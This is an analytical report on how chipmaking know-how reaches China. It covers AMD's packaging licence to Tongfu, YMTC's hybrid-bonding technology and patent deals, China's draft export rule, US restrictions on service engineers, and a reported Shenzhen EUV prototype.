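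According to Wilcox, AMD disclosed a technology licence in October 2015, describing it as non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable, but did not include the agreement in its filings. AMD's later notice of the completed sale does not mention a licence. The details come from Tongfu's December 2016 reply to China's securities regulator. In Wilcox's translation, the licence is also "fully paid" and free, and the two plants may use AMD's technology to serve "AMD and other customers". It continues even if AMD sells its remaining shares.

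The two companies' accounts agree on how long the licence lasts, but the terms on payment and customers come only from Tongfu's reply. Tongfu described the licence as "global", but it covers work only at Suzhou and Penang, and the plants cannot transfer it. (Wilcox's summary adds Zhejiang, apparently by mistake.) These terms give Tongfu no right to use AMD's technology at its other factories.

The licence may have been less valuable to Tongfu than the working organisation it acquired, including the staff's tacit knowledge. When AMD announced the deal in October 2015, it said the venture would combine its plants and "experienced workforce" with Tongfu's expertise. SMIC had to recruit TSMC's engineers one by one and CXMT hid some of its hires, but Tongfu acquired a whole workforce without having to move anyone. Tongfu's chairman expected the venture to raise the company's flip-chip packaging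 to a world-class level, according to the press release in MacSurfer's *AMD and Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics Close on Semiconductor Assembly and Test Joint Venture*.

### How far later controls can reach

Wilcox argues that the licence puts Tongfu beyond the reach of current American rules, because they control the movement of items and cannot take back technology that AMD transferred by contract nine years before the United States began to regulate packaging. This is true of the knowledge delivered in 2016, which staff at the two plants have used for a decade.

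But AMD's licence does not bind the US government, which can still restrict what Tongfu receives in future. Tongfu was on no American export control list when Wilcox wrote in April 2026. If the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, it could lose access to new machines, spare parts and software, including those for Suzhou and Penang. Jinhua's experience suggests that this could do serious damage, although Tongfu's plants were already in full production and would probably last longer on their existing equipment than Jinhua did. American rules also cover re-exports and transfers within a country, so moving controlled technology to a third plant could need the US government's permission as well as AMD's.

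The licence is also a poor guide to what Tongfu can do with newer methods. AMD described it as covering technology that AMD owned and used for packaging at the existing plants. AMD's later MI300X AI processor uses advanced 2.5D packaging that TSMC carries out in Taiwan. The terms that Wilcox quotes do not oblige AMD to teach Tongfu later techniques, and AMD could not hand over TSMC's. Wilcox replies, in effect, that work on substrates is a foundation for more advanced packaging. That is plausible, but a plant good at flip-chip packaging still has to make or buy interposers, learn to place several expensive dies on each one without damaging any, and keep the assembly flat as it heats up. Tongfu told investors in March 2026 that it was working on packages that combine several dies.

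The United States already restricts which chips Tongfu can receive. Since 13 April 2025, companies have needed a licence to ship advanced computing chips through a packaging firm that is not on an approved list. No Chinese firm is on the list, and the Penang plant cannot qualify because its ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule should keep many foreign-made AI chips away from Tongfu. It probably has much less effect on chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, since neither company is likely to apply for a US licence.

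Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, was already an important Tongfu customer in 2016, and Tongfu mentioned it to the regulator in a passage about the former AMD plants. Wilcox found no public filing showing whether Tongfu has used AMD's technology for anyone else, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether Penang packages Huawei's Ascend AI chips. He also points to a Malaysian plan to install Ascend chips, which the government withdrew within a day in May 2025, but this is weak evidence about the Penang plant because a data centre can use chips packaged anywhere.

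AMD would also suffer if Washington cut Tongfu off, because it now needs Tongfu's plants to ship its products. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025, up 25% on the year before, and Wilcox judges that no other supplier could take on that volume for its main processors. Tongfu once needed AMD's plants to learn, and AMD's orders probably still keep some know-how flowing, because a packaging plant has to learn the requirements of each new processor and find out why early samples fail. The US government could restrict that exchange much more easily than it could undo the licence, but doing so would badly hurt AMD.

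### YMTC's foreign partners

YMTC's predecessor was XMC, which ran the Wuhan fab that SMIC had managed in 2008. XMC made NOR flash, a type of memory that mostly holds program code, for the American company Spansion. In early 2015 the two companies agreed to develop 3D NAND together. Spansion had never sold 3D NAND, but its chips stored charge in an insulating film, as most 3D NAND does, so it had relevant experience.

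YMTC took over the effort when it was founded in 2016. 雅萱 (2026), in *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火”*, writes that YMTC produced China's first 3D NAND in October 2017 through its own research and "international cooperation", without naming the partner. The date fits the Spansion project, but it doesn't show how much of the chip came from Spansion and how much YMTC's engineers developed themselves.

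Foreign patents were as much of a problem as foreign know-how. Five companies held nearly 90% of NAND production and patents, and 雅萱 writes that a newcomer had to worry more about being sued than about whether it could make the chips. YMTC had built up 5,611 patents of its own by March 2026, and it spent about 16 billion yuan on research from 2023 to that date, roughly 9% of its revenue, according to prospectus figures in 财经网's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026). YMTC also disclosed in the prospectus that it reached a patent cross-licence with a leading international manufacturer in 2025. 华尔街见闻's *长存控股闯关IPO* repeats this, but neither account names the other party.

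### Making one chip from two wafers

A NAND chip needs control circuits as well as memory cells. The circuits select cells, supply the voltages that write and erase them, and move data in and out. Samsung and SK Hynix saved space by building these circuits first and stacking the cells on top. Adding hundreds of layers then puts stress on the finished circuits. 凤凰网's *日媒：为量产400层闪存，三星海力士排队向长江存储要授权* (2026) reports that this stress can damage the circuits as the stack approaches 400 layers.

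YMTC's method, which it calls Xtacking, avoids the problem by making the cells on one wafer and the circuits on another. 华尔街见闻's *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年* reports that the two wafers go through separate production lines. Each line can therefore use the temperatures and materials that suit its wafer, and both can run at the same time.

YMTC then joins the wafers by hybrid bonding, the technique involved in the case of the SK Hynix employee who leaked secrets to HiSilicon. Each wafer has copper pads set into an insulating surface. A fab polishes both wafers almost perfectly flat, but must leave the pads a few nanometres below the insulator. It then turns one wafer over, lines up the pads and brings the surfaces together. The insulators stick at once, and heating the pair makes the copper expand until facing pads meet and fuse. The pads never touch if they are too low, and they hold the wafers apart if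 they stick out.

According to 凤凰网, teardowns found that memory cells take up more than 90% of an Xtacking chip, compared with 65 to 75% of a conventional one. For the same area of memory cells, a chip that is 90% cells would be about 22% smaller than one that is 70% cells. YMTC itself puts the reduction at about 25%, a figure cited by 雅萱.

The drawback is that YMTC has to process a second wafer, and bonding combines the faults of both. A fab that joins whole wafers can't avoid bonding some good dies to bad ones. If 95% of the dies on each wafer work, the faults are independent and bonding adds none of its own, about 90% of the finished chips work. 凤凰网 reports yields above 90% for YMTC's current 267-layer product. If that is right, the two wafers must average about 95% before bonding, which is very good for a company that has been making 3D NAND for less than ten years.

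Sony was using hybrid bonding in phone-camera sensors by 2016, but YMTC was the first to mass-produce 3D NAND with it. YMTC began with a 64-layer chip in 2019 and followed it with a 232-layer one in 2022, according to 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026). In late 2022, American equipment controls, the Entity List and the loss of its American engineers interrupted its progress. YMTC already owned the design, so the controls could slow later generations but not take away its existing patents.

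### The reported licences to Samsung and SK Hynix

South Korean media reported in February 2025 that Samsung had licensed YMTC's hybrid bonding patents. 凤凰网 says the story came from a single source and that Samsung has never confirmed it. In November 2026, Nikkei Asia cited three unnamed people who said Samsung and SK Hynix had obtained parts of the Xtacking technology through cross-licences. 凤凰网, which relayed the report, notes that none of the three companies had confirmed it.

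The statement in YMTC's prospectus is therefore the best evidence that a deal exists. The statement's date fits the first report about Samsung, but its description would also fit other manufacturers. 凤凰网 reports that Samsung's tenth-generation NAND, which uses bonding, went into mass production in August 2026, and that SK Hynix has shown a 375-layer chip. The Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu reports in *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) that SK Hynix's chip also uses bonding. These products are some indirect evidence of a deal because they give both companies a reason to want such licences, but they do not show that either company has signed one.

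Even if the reports are right, YMTC may not have taught either company anything. Like the patent licence in TSMC's first settlement with SMIC, a licence to YMTC's patents would not transfer new knowledge. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted it, generally for 20 years from the application, so Samsung would be paying for YMTC's promise not to sue.

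A know-how licence, such as IBM's to SMIC, supplies manufacturing details that patents leave out. A patent has to give a skilled reader enough information to reproduce the invention, but a single working sample would meet that standard, whereas a memory maker has to produce millions of chips at a profit. For example, a bonding patent might describe how the copper pads are arranged but omit the polishing settings that leave every pad at the right depth.

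Samsung and SK Hynix already knew far more than YMTC about producing memory in volume, but YMTC had published more patents on hybrid bonding. It published 119 from 2017 to January 2024, compared with 83 for Samsung and 11 for SK Hynix, according to figures from the research firm KnowMade cited by 凤凰网. These counts don't measure the quality of the patents, but they may help explain why the Korean companies might prefer a licence to years of litigation. Kioxia and Sandisk have also made bonded NAND since 2023, using their own process.

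In a cross-licence, each company lets the other use its patents. This would protect YMTC from infringement claims by Samsung, which could matter a good deal if YMTC sells more abroad. YMTC has been suing Micron for patent infringement since 2023, and 凤凰网 reports that the industry sees such cases partly as a way to gain bargaining power for deals like this. The Entity List does not by itself prevent a cross-licence, since it restricts what companies export to YMTC, not their right to use its patents.

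### China's draft export rule

Beijing may now want a say in such deals. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. It would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The ministries plan to ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the design of 3D flash memory and of 2.5D and 3D AI chips among the technologies that would need a licence.

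The trade press covered the memory provision only in December. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, reported on 7 December that companies would need a licence to export 3D NAND bonding technology and that the rule also covers DRAM, but not finished chips or solid-state drives. According to HardverFokusz.hu, a memory design would need a licence if it uses wafer bonding, moves data at 1.5 gigabits a second or more, or stores at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre.

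These details need checking against the ministries' technical annex, since HardverFokusz.hu misdates the draft to 2024. The word "or" greatly affects the rule's scope. If meeting any one test is enough, the rule would cover almost every modern memory design, because even older DDR4 memory moves data faster than 1.5 gigabits a second on each line. If a design has to meet all three, the rule would cover hardly any DRAM. The density in the third test is 40 times the current American threshold for advanced DRAM.

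Public comments closed on 15 November. Downing still called the rule a draft three weeks later, as did DIGITIMES's *中國擬限制NAND技術出口 衝擊三星、SK海力士與長存專利合作* (2026) on 8 December, and neither reported any change to the text. One part has been in force since 16 October, however, and requires companies to register before they export any of the 40 technologies. The ministries say this includes licensing intellectual property for use abroad and exports already under way.

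It is unclear how this would apply to the reported Korean licences. The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes, and patents are published. But the right to use a patented invention remains private, and the registration rule covers licences of that right. It is also unclear whether a patent licence is "complete" when it is signed or only when the last payment falls due. The ministry also promises automatic licences for some joint research and for having chips made abroad, and it says the revision is not aimed at any country.

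If Beijing blocked a patent licence, the effect would differ from that of the American controls on Chinese fabs. Samsung would keep its machines and its engineers would still know how to bond wafers, but the company would lose its protection from lawsuits. That loss would matter most in countries where Samsung sells chips and YMTC holds patents. YMTC has filed more than 4,000 patent applications in the United States since 2018.

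## Service engineers in Chinese factories, and the 2022 rule on US persons

A company can acquire know-how permanently through a single licence, but a chipmaking machine needs its maker's support for as long as it runs. Much of that support comes from engineers who work inside the customer's fab. YMTC lost some of these engineers in October 2022, when new American rules led its US suppliers to withdraw their staff.

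### From installation to process advice

A large machine arrives in sections. The maker's engineers assemble it, connect it to power, gases, cooling water and vacuum pumps, and calibrate it. To calibrate a scanner, they expose test wafers, measure how far each pattern landed from its intended position and enter corrections. The machine then has to pass the fab's acceptance test. A deposition machine, for example, might have to lay an even film of the agreed thickness on several dozen wafers in a row.

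ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's policy analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026). For instance, the laser in a DUV scanner wears out and an engineer has to replace it. ASML claims on its *Customer support* page that it meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. Shen Bo, the company's China president, said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that customers often phone his staff at two or three in the morning.

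Fabs need service engineers quickly because slow repairs greatly reduce output. If a machine runs for 500 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 5 hours, it is available 99% of the time. If the fab's own staff need 50 hours to find the same fault, availability drops to 91%. At 250 hours it drops to 67%, so a fab that can eventually fix everything may still lose a third of its capacity.

Some of this work teaches the customer very little. When an engineer replaces a laser, the fab does not learn how to make one. A software update teaches even less, because the fab cannot read the code it receives. The fab's engineers learn more if they are present when a fault is diagnosed. Acceptance tests also give the fab measurements from a machine that works properly, which staff can compare with later ones when problems appear.

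Service engineers pass on the most know-how when they help customers with process settings. Applied Materials and similar companies often send employees to help customers fine-tune their manufacturing, Bloomberg reported in Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. Shen told TMTPost that ASML's service also goes beyond repairs to helping customers optimise their processes. An engineer who has seen the same etching machine in five other fabs may know which setting to try first, and can say so without revealing anyone's recipe. One visit often includes both repairs and process help, so a government that wants to stop the process help will usually stop the repairs too.

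### Whom the US-persons rule covers

The US-persons rule took effect on 12 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It rests on an older ban on Americans helping foreign programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. The bureau can notify Americans that a particular activity might amount to such help, and in 2022 it notified them that supporting advanced chip production in China might do so. A year later, the bureau recorded a public comment on the rule objecting that no allied government had given its own citizens a similar notice.

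A "US person" is an American citizen, permanent resident or refugee anywhere in the world, anyone physically in the United States, or a company organised under American law. The National Law Review, summarising the official guidance, notes that this includes a company's foreign branches. The term does not cover a subsidiary incorporated in China, or the Chinese engineers who work for one. But the subsidiary still needs a licence to supply an advanced fab with American parts, software or technology. Until November 2023, an American manager there also needed a licence to approve a delivery of non-American parts.

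eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as in force in August 2026, requires an American to have a licence to authorise or make a delivery to an advanced Chinese fab, or to service equipment there. The rule applies to items outside US jurisdiction, since other rules already cover the rest. "Items" in these regulations include technology as well as goods, so an American also needs a licence to send such a fab a Korean process recipe that contains nothing American.

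"Support" has a much narrower meaning for chips than for weapons programmes, where it covers any contract, service or employment that a person knows may help. For chips, it covers only deliveries and servicing, and the rule excludes clerical work, published information and anything not directly related to providing or servicing specific items. An American executive at a Chinese chipmaker could probably negotiate a bank loan without a licence. General advice on where to look for a yield problem is harder to classify, because it is unclear when an experienced person's judgement becomes "technology".

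The rule applies only to people who know what their work is for, but no one can avoid it by refusing to find out. The bureau warned that "self-blinding" is a violation, and that a customer's signed statement is useful but not conclusive. An American who cannot tell whether a fab's chips are advanced still needs a licence for chipmaking items, as under the export rule for advanced fabs.

In October 2023 the bureau narrowed the rule and clarified that servicing includes installation. The rule no longer applies to individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or one of a group of friendly countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, provided that no Chinese company has a majority stake. The bureau wanted to avoid giving allied companies a reason not to employ Americans. The rule still applies to American companies, which are US persons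 themselves. The table applies the current text to some typical cases. It covers only the US-persons rule, and a licence may still be necessary for American parts or technology.

| Who does the work | Where | Licence needed under the US-persons rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An American employed by YMTC, repairing a Japanese machine | YMTC's advanced fab | Yes |
| An American employed by ASML | The same fab | No, since November 2023 |
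| A Dutch or Chinese citizen employed by ASML in China | The same fab | No |
| Lam Research, sending an American to service a foreign-made machine | The same fab | Yes for the company, no for the engineer |
| An American employed by a Chinese fab that makes only older chips | That fab | No |
| An American employed by Samsung | Samsung's own plant in Xi'an | No |

The last row reflects a later change. The original rule covered any advanced fab in China, but the current one covers only fabs whose owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

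### The withdrawal from YMTC

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began pulling employees out of YMTC within days of the rule's release, according to unnamed sources cited by Transport Topics. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, puts the number at dozens of technical staff and reports that KLA and Lam paused upgrades to machines already installed. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, confirmed on an earnings call that the company had stopped shipments and support where the rules required it. Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue the following year, according to Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam's Revenue* (2022).

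The effect of the US-persons rule is hard to separate from that of the other measures. The same package restricted equipment, and the Commerce Department had also just put YMTC on its "unverified list", which limits access to American technology. Bloomberg's sources could not say which of these measures had prompted the withdrawal.

ASML is Dutch, so its reaction is better evidence about the rule itself. Pan, Cao and Qu report in *Tech war*, citing a source, that ASML sent a memo telling its American staff, including green card holders, not to serve customers in China directly or indirectly while it worked out which fabs the rule affected. Chinese chip companies had the same problem in their senior ranks. In *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*, Cao found dozens of executives with American citizenship in the published profiles of listed companies.

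Some companies stopped more work than the rule required. In 2023, the bureau expressed regret that companies may have stopped activities it had never restricted. A vague rule with severe penalties can deter people from lawful work, at least until lawyers have reviewed it, and a fab can lose repair service that the rule allows.

How far non-American engineers could fill the gap depended on the supplier. ASML could send Dutch or Chinese engineers in place of Americans, and since the 2023 change it has not needed to. It already had a large local staff, which grew from about 500 in early 2018 to more than 1,600 at the end of 2023, according to TMTPost. An American toolmaker could not solve its problem by sending non-American engineers, because the controls covered the company itself and its parts and manuals were American. Lam was laying off staff in China that winter. Yuan, writing for the Chinese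 trade site JW Insights, cited a source who said that employees without work were on basic pay and would lose their contracts if they could not resume soon. The laid-off engineers knew Lam's machines well and were now looking for jobs in China, where many of those machines were installed.

American companies continued to service some Chinese fabs. McGuire told Congress that they had halted all maintenance, remote and on site, at advanced ones. But the restriction applies to particular buildings rather than to whole companies, and one Chinese company may run both advanced and older fabs. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that toolmakers had sold equipment and maintenance services to companies on which Beijing's chip plans depend. Applied Materials was still withdrawing service from some Chinese customers in 2025, which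 cost it $400 million in revenue that financial year, according to TrendForce, citing Bloomberg.

YMTC kept operating. One of Bloomberg's sources expected it to run some lines on stockpiled components, and by 2026 it was reportedly getting good yields from its 267-layer NAND. It did much better than Jinhua had in 2018, and I suspect the main reason is timing. Jinhua's service engineers left before its process was ready, when a fab has most to learn from them. YMTC had already been in volume production for three years, and its staff had seen most of the common faults. But we can't tell from YMTC how a fab would do with no outside help, because Japanese and Dutch suppliers could still send people. McGuire, drawing on the same congressional investigation, also lists YMTC among the top 30 customers of every major toolmaker from 2022 to 2024.

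The withdrawal also made it harder for Washington to monitor the machines. One public comment on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese fabs might resell them to military suppliers. The bureau responded in 2023 partly by pointing out that toolmakers usually have staff on site. Once those staff leave, American officials have to rely more on inspections, which need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

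### Service from the Netherlands and Japan

Dutch and Japanese companies have more freedom. ChinaTalk reports that both governments let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including machines they could no longer sell there. McGuire adds that allied engineers still work on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs. The MATCH Act would press the allies to restrict such work.

In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands planned to let some of ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts lapse at the end of the year. Van Gerven's *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (2024) says the measure seemed to be aimed at the company's best immersion scanners. Pandaily's *ASML* (2025) mentions reports that some of these licences did expire. Yet ASML said in March 2025 that it would keep providing maintenance in China and was upgrading its existing repair centre in Beijing, as Feng also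 reported.

These accounts are compatible if the Dutch licences apply to particular machines and their controlled parts, and not to an engineer's work in general. ASML could then be unable to replace a certain component in its newest scanners while still servicing hundreds of older ones. This is only a guess, since the Dutch government has not published the terms of individual licences. There is even less information about Japan, as neither McGuire nor ChinaTalk describes a Japanese limit on what Tokyo Electron's engineers may repair.

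### How long a machine lasts without its maker

Shen of ASML told TMTPost that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China by the end of 2023. People who expect Chinese fabs to cope often cite this figure, but it includes metrology machines, which only measure wafers. The count also goes back to ASML's first delivery in 1988, so it must include many machines that are no use for advanced chips. By comparison, China bought 90 immersion scanners in 2024 and 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire.

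ASML was looking after the 1,400 machines, so they are not evidence that a fab can manage without the company. It had more than one employee in China for every machine, although some of those people develop software or sell equipment. If anything, the ratio suggests that the machines need a lot of attention.

Unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk give the most pessimistic forecast, that all the machines would be inoperable within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. McGuire, who is a little more cautious, thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML, and that its advanced production would degrade. Neither forecast includes data on failure rates.

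A rough calculation shows how often scanners would have to break down for the one-year forecast to hold. Suppose each of a fab's 20 scanners breaks down once every two years on average, with a fault that only ASML can fix. With no spare parts, the fab would lose about eight scanners in the first year and still have about seven after two years. With 15 suitable spares, it would lose none for about 18 months. To lose 19 of the 20 within a year, each scanner would have to break down this way every four months or so. This seems too often for a machine that factories expect to use for decades, though the calculation leaves out causes that could stop every scanner at once, such as an expired software key.

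A scanner can also become useless for advanced chips long before it stops working. If nobody can calibrate it properly and its alignment drifts by several nanometres, it may still print 28-nanometre chips well enough, but it will ruin many of the cuts in multi-patterned 7-nanometre chips. A fab would probably move such a machine to less demanding chips. The first sign of decline would then be lower yields at 7 nanometres, which outsiders would struggle to see.

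ChinaTalk's own author doubts that the fabs would grind to a halt. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China and often use local subcontractors, and these people would still be there after their employers had gone, available at a higher salary. They would keep their memory of past faults, which is the tacit part of the job. They would lose the manuals, the diagnostic software and the colleagues abroad who handle the strangest cases. ASML's job advertisements warn that the work involves technology controlled under US regulations, so an engineer who took documents to a Chinese fab might break American law, but it would be very difficult to enforce that in Shanghai. (Some former ASML engineers have reportedly gone further and joined a Chinese project to build an EUV machine.)

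Parts are the harder problem. The lasers in ASML's scanners come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and ChinaTalk describes a busy trade in unauthorised parts built from leaked designs. There is some evidence that fabs can already use parts from other sources. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML scanners with second-hand components and outside engineers, which helped keep 7-nanometre production going. But ASML was still servicing machines in China at the time, and the supply of second-hand parts depends on others scrapping their scanners.

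I expect that a complete withdrawal of allied service would cause a slow decline, starting with the most advanced chips. No large Chinese fab has lost all its foreign suppliers at once while in full production, so this is untested. Etching and deposition would probably recover first, because Chinese toolmakers in those areas are close to the standard that advanced chips require. No Chinese machine can yet replace an ASML immersion scanner, and ChinaTalk argues that losing those scanners could end advanced chipmaking in the country for some years.

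### Foreign-owned plants and their annual licences

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC has a fab in Nanjing. These plants need American machines and parts just as YMTC does, but the United States has never wanted to shut them down. In October 2022 it gave their owners temporary permission to continue. Intel, which was selling the Dalian business to SK Hynix, received a one-year authorisation for it, according to S&P Global.

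In 2023 the Biden administration replaced these short-term permissions with validated end-user status, which SMIC had once held. For these plants, the status covered most American goods, software and technology. On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration called this a loophole and announced that it was ending it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). According to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, warned that the change might help YMTC and CXMT take business from the Korean companies unless Washington also acted against those two firms.

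Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all lost their old status on the same day. Samsung and SK Hynix got annual licences in its place. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported the first ones at the end of 2025, citing unnamed sources. American officials indicated that the licences were for maintaining production, not for expansion or major upgrades, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses* (2026), a component distributor's summary.

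The line between maintaining a business and improving it has proved difficult to hold, because a memory plant that never upgrades falls behind on cost within a few years. By August 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants, with upgrades planned through 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026). In October Samsung confirmed to Reuters that it was modernising its Chinese operations and said it was working closely with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Reuters: Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы* (2026).

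SK Hynix wanted American machines to expand its Dalian plant, and argued that the profits would help pay for new memory plants in New York. US officials held up the approval, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* that the New York investment was worth $45 billion and depended on a tax incentive with a year-end deadline. On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm, the SK Hynix subsidiary behind the plan, had dropped it, but Solidigm said it was considering various options and had not made a decision.

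Annual licences let Washington reconsider its decision each year, which helps it in negotiations but makes planning difficult for companies that must order machines a year ahead. On 9 December 2026, three weeks before their licences expired, Samsung and SK Hynix had reportedly still not received permission to bring equipment into their Chinese plants in 2027 (아이뉴스24, 2026, *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박*).

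## The Shenzhen EUV prototype and former ASML engineers

Chinese fabs would depend far less on ASML and its service engineers if China could build its own scanners. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip as of December 2025. ASML doubts that the project has achieved much.

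### What Reuters' sources described

Two unnamed people who know the project described the machine, its builders and its condition to Reuters, and a third person supported their account of Huawei's role. Reuters also reviewed recruitment policies, patent filings and auction listings, but these show only that China was hiring lithography experts and that old ASML machines were on sale there. The Reuters report gives no figures for the prototype's power or accuracy.

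According to these people, the Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. One of them credited the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics with getting the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational. The optics still need a lot of work.

The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers and scientists. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. In 2019, China began a national drive to recruit lithography and other chip experts from abroad, offering bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Two Chinese employees still at ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching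 them since at least 2020. As with CXMT's hidden hires, the aliases suggest the organisers expected trouble but don't show that anyone brought documents.

The project gets parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. Two sources said it also uses export-restricted components from the Japanese scanner makers Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus if they succeed. The work gives them some of the tacit knowledge that the retired engineers already have.

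The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. This goal is much easier than commercial production, since a few good chips among thousands of bad ones would meet it.

### ASML's response

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, rejected the story in TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (May 2026). He argued that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine without having one, that ASML knows where all its EUV machines are, and that its staff in China have never had EUV training. In his view, this suggests "very little, if any, progress".

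A month later, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders he was worried that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any part "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). An internal ASML presentation reportedly listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China (Tom's Hardware, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

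These denials are compatible with most of what Reuters' sources described. ASML can be right about its own shipments even if a supplier's part reached Shenzhen through an intermediary, or if the team used parts from old DUV machines. Withholding EUV training from staff in China also doesn't prevent an engineer who learned the technology in the Netherlands from moving to China after retiring.

Fouquet is more convincing when he says that a complete EUV machine is very hard to copy without having one. But he also told TechCrunch that ASML could build its EUV machine only because 80% of it already existed in earlier products. A team with old DUV machines and former ASML engineers would have access to some of that 80%.

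### Inside an EUV machine

In ASML's light source, one laser pulse flattens each falling droplet of molten tin, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off the EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light, and flowing hydrogen carries away most of the tin that would otherwise soon coat the mirror. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, and Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source.

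Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a near-vacuum and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70% of the light at best. After ten reflections, only 2.8% is left. If each mirror reflected 65%, only 1.3% would be left, so slightly worse coatings would halve the light that gets through.

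The mirrors also have to be very smooth, because bumps scatter light into parts of the pattern that should stay dark. If a mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

The mask is another mirror, with the circuit pattern on it in a light-absorbing material. The machine lights one narrow strip of the mask at a time, moving the mask and the wafer in sync until it has projected the whole pattern. In ASML's newest model, the stage that carries the wafer positions it to within a nanometre, and checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second (Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*).

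Before each exposure, a measurement system maps the height of the wafer's surface and finds marks left by earlier layers. Software then steers the stage to follow the map. It also has to correct for the mirrors, which change shape very slightly during a run as they absorb light and warm up. Even if every part works well alone, the machine can print badly if the corrections come late or are based on a poor measurement.

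### From light to working chips

In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, a sceptical editorial in the Dutch trade press, van Gerven (2025) writes that hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried. He objects that Reuters gave no details of the optics, masks, wafer stages or measurement. This is slightly unfair about the optics, since Reuters did describe the Changchun institute's work. But nothing published about the prototype shows that it can print a useful pattern.

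Chinese EUV light sources are still weak. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, published in mid-2026, reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a source with just over 15 watts and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. The company needs another three to five years to bring the source to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The power of the Shenzhen machine's light source is not public.

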